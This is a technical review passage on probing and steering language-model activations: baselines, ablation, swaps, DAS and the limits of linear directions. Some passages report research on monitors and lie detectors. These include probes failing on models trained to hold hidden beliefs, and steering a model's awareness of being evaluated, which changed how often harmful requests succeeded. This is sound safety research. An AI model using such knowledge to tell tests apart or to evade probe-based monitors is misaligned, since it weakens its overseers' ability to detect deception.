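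Garg could calculate these limits exactly because he had generated the data. For published language-model probes, he set the ceiling to 1, which can only lower U. U will be too high if the estimated ceiling is too low, or if the floor is too low, for example because the text classifier was poorly trained.

U is also misleading when the floor is well below chance. A text classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, so the floor was 0.00. On the same transfer, the probe for Llama-2-70B was 55% accurate. The formula would give U = 0.55, as if the probe had recovered more than half of the available signal, when it was barely better than guessing. Garg therefore reports the raw scores in such cases.

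### Controlling for the model's own confidence

Information that a text classifier can't find may still be present in the model's output probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the highest of these is a simple measure of its confidence. If a probe for errors only detects low confidence, a monitor could get the same information from the output probabilities without using activations.

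Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested this with probes for loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. He measured the partial correlation between the probe's score and the loss, which is the correlation left after removing what other variables explain. For a score x, a loss y and one control variable z, it is

(r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

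where each r is an ordinary correlation. If all three correlations have a strength of 0.6, with lower confidence going with higher scores and higher loss, the partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.36)/0.64 = 0.375.

Carmichael used rank correlations and controlled for confidence and the length of the activation vector. In GPT-2, these controls lowered the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, they removed an average of 60.3% of the raw signal (range 43.8% to 75.8%). Loss is closely tied to confidence almost by definition, so the controls may well remove a smaller share of the signal for properties such as truth or deception.

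In GPT-2, a probe had a partial correlation of 0.292. Ten probes trained on shuffled labels all scored lower, averaging 0.014, so the remaining signal wasn't noise. Some of it may still have been available from the model's output probabilities or final layer. Controlling for how evenly the model spread its probabilities lowered the correlation to 0.211. In a separate test, controlling for the predictions of a small network trained on the final layer left a correlation of 0.140.

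How much of the signal survives varies between models of similar size. The partial correlation was 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 3B but 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B, below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection. Where the signal survives, it can be useful. On question-answering tasks, a probe trained on Wikipedia text and set to flag 20% of cases caught about one in eight of the confident errors that a confidence-based monitor missed.

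A large drop under this control means that the probe adds less to a monitor than its raw score suggests. The probe may still be reading something real, since the model does compute its confidence.

### The floor depends on the question

Choosing a floor means deciding what counts as too simple to be interesting. Garg tried three for the black and white Othello squares. A classifier that used only the square's position and the move number was 62% accurate. Adding whether the square was among the last four moves raised this to 66%, and adding who had placed a disc there raised it to 80%. A non-linear probe with 89% accuracy closed 72%, 68% and 45% of the gap between these floors and perfect accuracy. The right floor depends on the question. The highest is right for asking whether the model tracks flips, and the lowest for asking whether it encodes more than the square's position and the move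 number.

Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe's score, and reporting several floors if there is no obvious choice. This matters because the floor can also be computed from the full text. A powerful enough language model reading the same statement could judge its truth as well as any probe, which would leave no headroom even if the probed model does represent truth.

A probe score below the baseline doesn't prove that the signal is absent either. The activations may have lost some of the simple information the baseline uses while gaining something new, in which case a classifier given both the activations and the baseline's input would beat a classifier given only one of them. This comparison, called conditional probing, can reveal new information that comparing the two separate scores would miss.

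Beating a baseline, even a demanding one, doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into many features and ranked them once by how closely they aligned with a probe's weights and once by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two rankings overlapped only weakly. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed the probe's score but not the model's answer.

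## Testing whether the model uses the signal

A probe that beats every baseline has detected information in the activations, but later layers may not use it. To test whether they do, researchers change the activations while the model runs and see whether its output changes. They can remove the probe direction, add it, or swap its value between two inputs.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Let d be the probe direction scaled to length 1, and μ the average activation. An activation h has position d·(h − μ) along this direction. Suppose true statements average +2 and false ones −2, and the model is processing a false statement whose activation is at −1.5.

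Removal sets the position to 0 for every input and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged:

h′ = h − (d·(h − μ))d

Addition, or steering, moves the activation by a chosen multiple α of the distance Δ between the two averages:

h′ = h + αΔd

Here Δ is 4, so a strength of α = 1 moves the false statement from −1.5 to +2.5.

A swap needs two inputs. The documentation of *pyvene* (2024), a software library for such experiments, uses "The capital of Spain is" as the base and "The capital of Italy is" as the source. The researcher runs the model on the source and stores an activation, then runs it on the base and puts the stored activation in the same place. If the model now answers "Rome", that activation carried what the model needed to identify the country. To test a single direction, the researcher copies only the position along it:

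h′ = h_base + (d·h_source − d·h_base)d

If the source is a true statement at +1.8, the false statement moves to +1.8.

| Intervention | The output changes as predicted | The output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The model relied on something along this direction | The model can do without this direction, but may use another copy of the information |
| Addition | The direction can influence the output, at this strength | The model may ignore the direction, or the strength, layer or token may be wrong |
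| Swap | The difference between the two inputs along this direction can change the answer | Later layers may ignore it, or other tokens may still carry the original value |

Addition can succeed even where removal changes little, as with Gilg and colleagues' preference direction in Gemma.

### Random directions and general damage

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, gives a clear example of models using a signal. Srivastav found the direction that best separates English from Chinese text in several models and added it to their activations as they generated text. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, adding it at a strength of 5 raised the share of Chinese characters from almost zero to 99.4%, while a random direction of the same length raised it to only 2.7%. Steering toward English lowered the share from 89.0% to 0.1%, while the random control lowered it to only 86.6%.

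The random control is necessary because any large enough push may change the output. But one random direction may not be enough. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes a method that rotates activations within a plane. Rotating within random planes had little or no effect in five of six models but caused erratic changes in the sixth.

An intervention can also change the answer by damaging the model. Srivastav therefore measured repetition, compared the meaning of steered and unsteered replies, and gave the model 200 easy science questions. Moderate steering could preserve meaning and performance, but strong steering in late layers often produced repetitive text. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports that steering tends to degrade performance and recommends checking for this with small versions of standard benchmarks.

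Even with these controls, steering at a strength of 5 moves the activation five times the average distance between English and Chinese text, which is probably further than ordinary inputs move it. Removing the axis changed the language only at late layers, whereas steering towards English worked over a much wider range of layers. The model can evidently respond to the direction at layers where it doesn't depend on it.

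*Decodability is Not Causality* applies similar controls to removal. Gemma-2-9B was instructed to answer wrongly when judging statements as "True" or "False". Removing features that both the truth probe and the model's output were sensitive to flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe was sensitive to flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so general damage doesn't explain the flips.

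In a run on 800 statements, removing the features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy did not rise, so the removal made the model less inclined to answer "True" without making it more honest.

### Refitting the probe after removal

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that a model may use a property even if removing a direction for it leaves the output unchanged, because the information may remain after the removal.

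In Jiang's example, the activation contains a label y twice, h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. If the model uses the second coordinate, its output won't change, even though that output depends entirely on y. If it uses the first, its performance will collapse while y is still available in the second.

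Jiang tested this on 60 small four-layer networks, training each of five designs four times on each of three tasks. The designs were a transformer and four networks that update a running state (Mamba, Mamba-2, LSTM and GRU). The tasks were tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (parity), tracking the order of three objects as they change places, and counting open brackets.

After removing one probe direction, Jiang fitted a new probe at the same layer. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. In a Mamba network trained on parity, probe accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. Removing the direction reduced the networks' own accuracy above chance by at most 4.9% on the parity and ordering tasks, but by up to nearly a third on brackets.

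Jiang concludes that neither a large drop nor a small one shows whether the network needs the property. This is right for large drops, but a large drop can still show use. If removing a direction does far more harm than removing random ones with similar variance, as it did on the bracket task, the network was relying on something along that direction, even if another copy existed.

Jiang then used INLP to remove further probe directions until new probes failed or the procedure reached a limit. The table shows the average results for parity, where a probe at chance has an accuracy of 0.5. The loss columns give the share of above-chance accuracy that the network lost.

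| Network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| GRU | 100 | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.024 |

On the parity and ordering tasks, the loss was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten network-task combinations. For random sets of the same size, the loss was at most 0.039. Jiang infers that the networks depend on the representations that had looked unused.

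By Jiang's own standard, some of these results don't test whether the network needs the parity signal. A new probe trained on the LSTM after erasure was still 85.9% accurate, so the procedure had not removed parity. In addition, the networks' task was to output parity, and in most cases Jiang erased it at the last layer, which is followed only by a normalisation step and the output layer. If the output layer is linear, as is usual, it works much like a linear probe for parity, so we'd expect it to fail once parity is no longer linearly readable.

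The bracket task is a better test for the transformer, because Jiang tried to erase the count after the first of the model's four layers. Removing 32 directions there eliminated 83% of the model's above-chance accuracy, compared with 4% for random directions. This is good evidence that the model uses those directions, though a new probe could still recover part of the count after 100 removals.

The choice of direction also affects how much information a single removal erases. If a label has two values, a linear probe can't predict it after the difference in means is removed, as in Lee, Seo and Lim's experiment. In Jiang's example, that difference is (1, 1), and removing it erases both copies of y. Removing the direction found by logistic regression may leave information that a linear probe can still use. With either direction, information may also survive in a non-linear form that a refitted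 linear probe can't detect.

A null result can also occur because activations hardly varied along the removed direction. In a pretrained Mamba model, the direction of Jiang's parity probe had no more variance than a random one. Removing it reduced the model's accuracy by 0.02%, but removing a larger set of directions eliminated almost all of the accuracy.

### Why unpenalised regression finds unused directions

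Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how regression can produce such directions. They consider probes that predict a number, such as a person's birth year, by minimising squared error. If we describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated, the probe's weight on each component is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, λ is 0 and the weight is the covariance divided by the variance. A direction with very little variance can therefore get a large weight from a tiny covariance.

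Such covariances arise by chance. In a sample of n examples, a direction unrelated to the target typically has a covariance with it of σ_v·σ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the direction and the target. Dividing by the variance σ_v² gives a typical weight of σ_f/(σ_v√n), which is larger for directions that vary less.

For example, suppose a dataset has 8,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1. The model uses a direction that has a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of 0.3 with the target. Another direction has a standard deviation of 0.01 and is unrelated to the target.

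| Direction | Covariance | Variance | Weight without penalty | Weight with λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 0.9 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.088 |
| Unrelated | 0.00011 | 0.0001 | 1.12 | 0.00009 |

Without a penalty, the unrelated direction gets 11 times the weight of the used one. This does little harm to the predictions, because the unrelated coordinate hardly varies. But it ruins a swap. Suppose two people's activations differ only along the used direction. Swapping along the unpenalised probe direction transfers a share of the difference equal to

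0.10² / (0.10² + 1.12²) = 0.008

or less than 1%. With the penalty, the swap transfers nearly all of it.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with prompts such as "{name} was born in 19", where the next digit gives the decade. They swapped activations between people along three directions at layer 8. Two came from probes, one without a penalty and one with λ = 10,000. The third came from distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction on the outcomes of swaps. The swap error is the average squared difference, in decades, between the model's answer and the source person's birth decade.

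| Direction | Prediction error | Swap error | Angle to DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Probe with penalty | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

The best predictor was useless for swapping, as its error of 13.7 was the same as with no intervention. The penalised probe roughly halved the error and pointed much closer to the DAS direction, even though it was trained only on birth years. However, Emneby and colleagues used swap results to choose the penalty, and tested it on the same data. A penalty that was too strong made the swaps worse again.

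Held-out testing would have identified the bad probe here. When the unpenalised probe was trained on 80% of the data, its error was 0.05 on those examples and 0.38 on the rest, while the penalised probe's error was nearly the same on both. But held-out testing did not reveal the problem in a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process. The unpenalised probe there predicted held-out data about ten times more accurately than the penalised one, yet steering with the unpenalised probe had almost no effect.

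The theory doesn't guarantee that a penalised probe finds the direction the model uses, and it doesn't cover logistic regression, which is more common for labels such as true and false. LDA also divides by variance, so it seems likely to have a similar problem. A direction meant for interventions should therefore come from a penalised probe or the difference in means, rather than from whichever probe scores highest.

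### When a swap works for the wrong reason

Researchers could use DAS instead of a probe to find directions that affect the output, but a direction trained to change the output may do so in a way the model never does on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen.

Suppose one coordinate of the activation carries the label, as −1 or +1, but no later layer uses it. A second coordinate is 0 for every normal input, but changing it would change the output. The base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0). Replacing the base's component along the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, with the source's adds (1, 1) to the base and gives (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, so the model appears to use the label. Swapping the whole activation gives (1, 0), which leaves the output unchanged.

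Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend comparing the effect of swapping part of an activation with the effect of swapping the whole activation. They prove that if we split an activation into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of swapping the parts add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole. A single part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping one DAS direction just before the output changed the model's verdict on film reviews 3.0 times as much as swapping the whole activation, so swapping the rest must have about −2.0 times the effect of swapping the whole.

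The usual training objective for DAS rewards ever larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole swap, most of the excess over that effect disappeared. A larger effect from a learned direction is therefore not stronger evidence that the model uses that direction.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted unused pathways in four language models to measure how often swaps succeed through such pathways. The planted pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, but an unusual activation could switch them on. When the models chose between "he" and "she", 81–100% of DAS's successes came mainly through the easily detectable kinds of planted pathway.

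In the original models, the problem looks less common. At most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on later units leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the most likely directions. Their check can miss pathways whose units each stay within their normal range. Probes are less prone to this problem because they aren't trained to change the output.

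### Personas that believe old falsehoods

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, November 2026) reports a case in which a probe tracks a change in the model's answers, but the answers don't seem to depend on what the probe reads. Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then said that 41–89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time were true, compared with 3–6% without the persona. The truth probes' scores for these statements also moved towards "true".

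Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the models' answers by only 0–13%. For example, if the persona raised the share of falsehoods called true from 5% to 65%, a 13% reduction would lower it to about 57%. If the models used these directions to answer, removing them should have undone most of the effect. Ghosh also fitted a probe at the position where the model writes its answer. The probe's score correlated with the answer at 0.82–0.94 but accounted for only 1–18% of the effect.

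Ghosh concludes that some other feature at the answer position is responsible, but is less certain about this mechanism than about the effect. Jiang's argument is a reason for caution, because the model may hold other copies of the truth signal. The null result would be much stronger if new probes fitted after the removal scored at chance. Even without that check, the result shows that a probe can predict answers well while its direction contributes little to them.

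A model's statements can also change while probe readings stay nearly the same. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that fine-tuning a model on a persona changed what the model said but had little effect on the truth probes' readings. A lie detector based on these probes could classify the same false statement differently depending on how the model acquired the persona.

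### Steering evaluation awareness at one layer or several

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) distinguished tests from deployment using model activations, with AUROCs of up to 0.86. When they added the corresponding direction at a single layer in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, AUROC changed by at most 0.017.

They had more success with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where they added the direction at layers 4, 9 and 15 together. This made the model worse at telling test transcripts from real ones, lowering its AUROC by up to 0.123. Harmful requests succeeded 7.5 percentage points less often when they steered the model towards "deployment" and 7.5 points more often when they steered it towards "evaluation". Random directions had none of these effects.

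Nayan and colleagues conclude that steering requires several layers. Their experiments can't establish this, because the single-layer and multi-layer tests used different models. The single-layer test also kept the strength at or below 1.2. Since later layers keep what earlier ones add to the residual stream, three additions may simply amount to a larger push. A fair comparison would use the same model and match the total size of the push.

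The single-layer result therefore doesn't show that those three models ignore the signal. The Llama result shows that the direction can affect behaviour, but not that it represents awareness of a test. A direction that represents the format of benchmark questions might have similar effects.

### Hewitt's case against relying on directions

The interventions so far are based on the assumption that a direction has one meaning and that moving further along it produces more of the same effect. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) challenges this assumption with two experiments on language models.

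In one experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steered the model towards one task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and adding α₂v, α₃v or α₄v steered it towards a different one. Under the linear hypothesis, a larger strength should produce a more intense version of the same concept. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task. If adding vectors combined their concepts, the sum should have produced both tasks.

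Later layers can behave this way because they aren't linear. For example, the combination

ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) + ReLU(x − 2)

is positive only when x is between 1 and 2. A few such units could produce one effect at a strength of 1.5, and others a different effect at 3.5.

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural because gradient descent found them for this purpose. Hewitt replies that nobody has defined "natural" precisely, that averages of activations are odd too, and that trained vectors steer better. The reply is partly convincing, but the experiments show only that such vectors exist, not how often a difference in means or a probe direction behaves this way. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

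Ordinary steering vectors are also unreliable, though less dramatically. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, starts from the observation that the same vector can work on one input and fail on another. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that on three of four tasks, difference-in-means vectors pushed behaviour the wrong way at most layers. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares 50 behaviours and finds no meaningful relationship between how far apart the positive and negative activations are and how well steering works. The clear separation that makes a probe accurate therefore doesn't reliably predict whether the probe's direction will steer the model.

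Steering a model successfully with a direction doesn't show what that direction represents. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke steering vectors for 950 concepts into the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many simpler parts. The feature matching the concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. This may be partly due to the autoencoder, since its features needn't match the model's own concepts.

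But linear methods often work. Srivastav's language directions worked in seven models from four families, and Kramár and colleagues' probes caught most of the cyberattack requests hidden in very long prompts. Hewitt acknowledges that steering and linear probes work well, but argues that finding a surprising amount of linear structure doesn't justify building safety methods that assume it is always there.

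Hewitt's experiments seem to be stronger evidence against steering than against probes. Adding a vector can create activations that no normal input produces, while a probe only reads activations that already occur. A monitor can also work even if the model doesn't use the probe's direction, as long as the probe's scores keep separating good behaviour from bad. Given these results, steering experiments should use several strengths and measure unrelated changes as well as the intended one.

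Probes still need demanding tests. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, evaluated lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the lies, all the detectors, including two activation probes, worked better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, which they verified in the models' written reasoning. On these models, the activation probes did much worse, while a language model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This comparison favours the language model, because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning.
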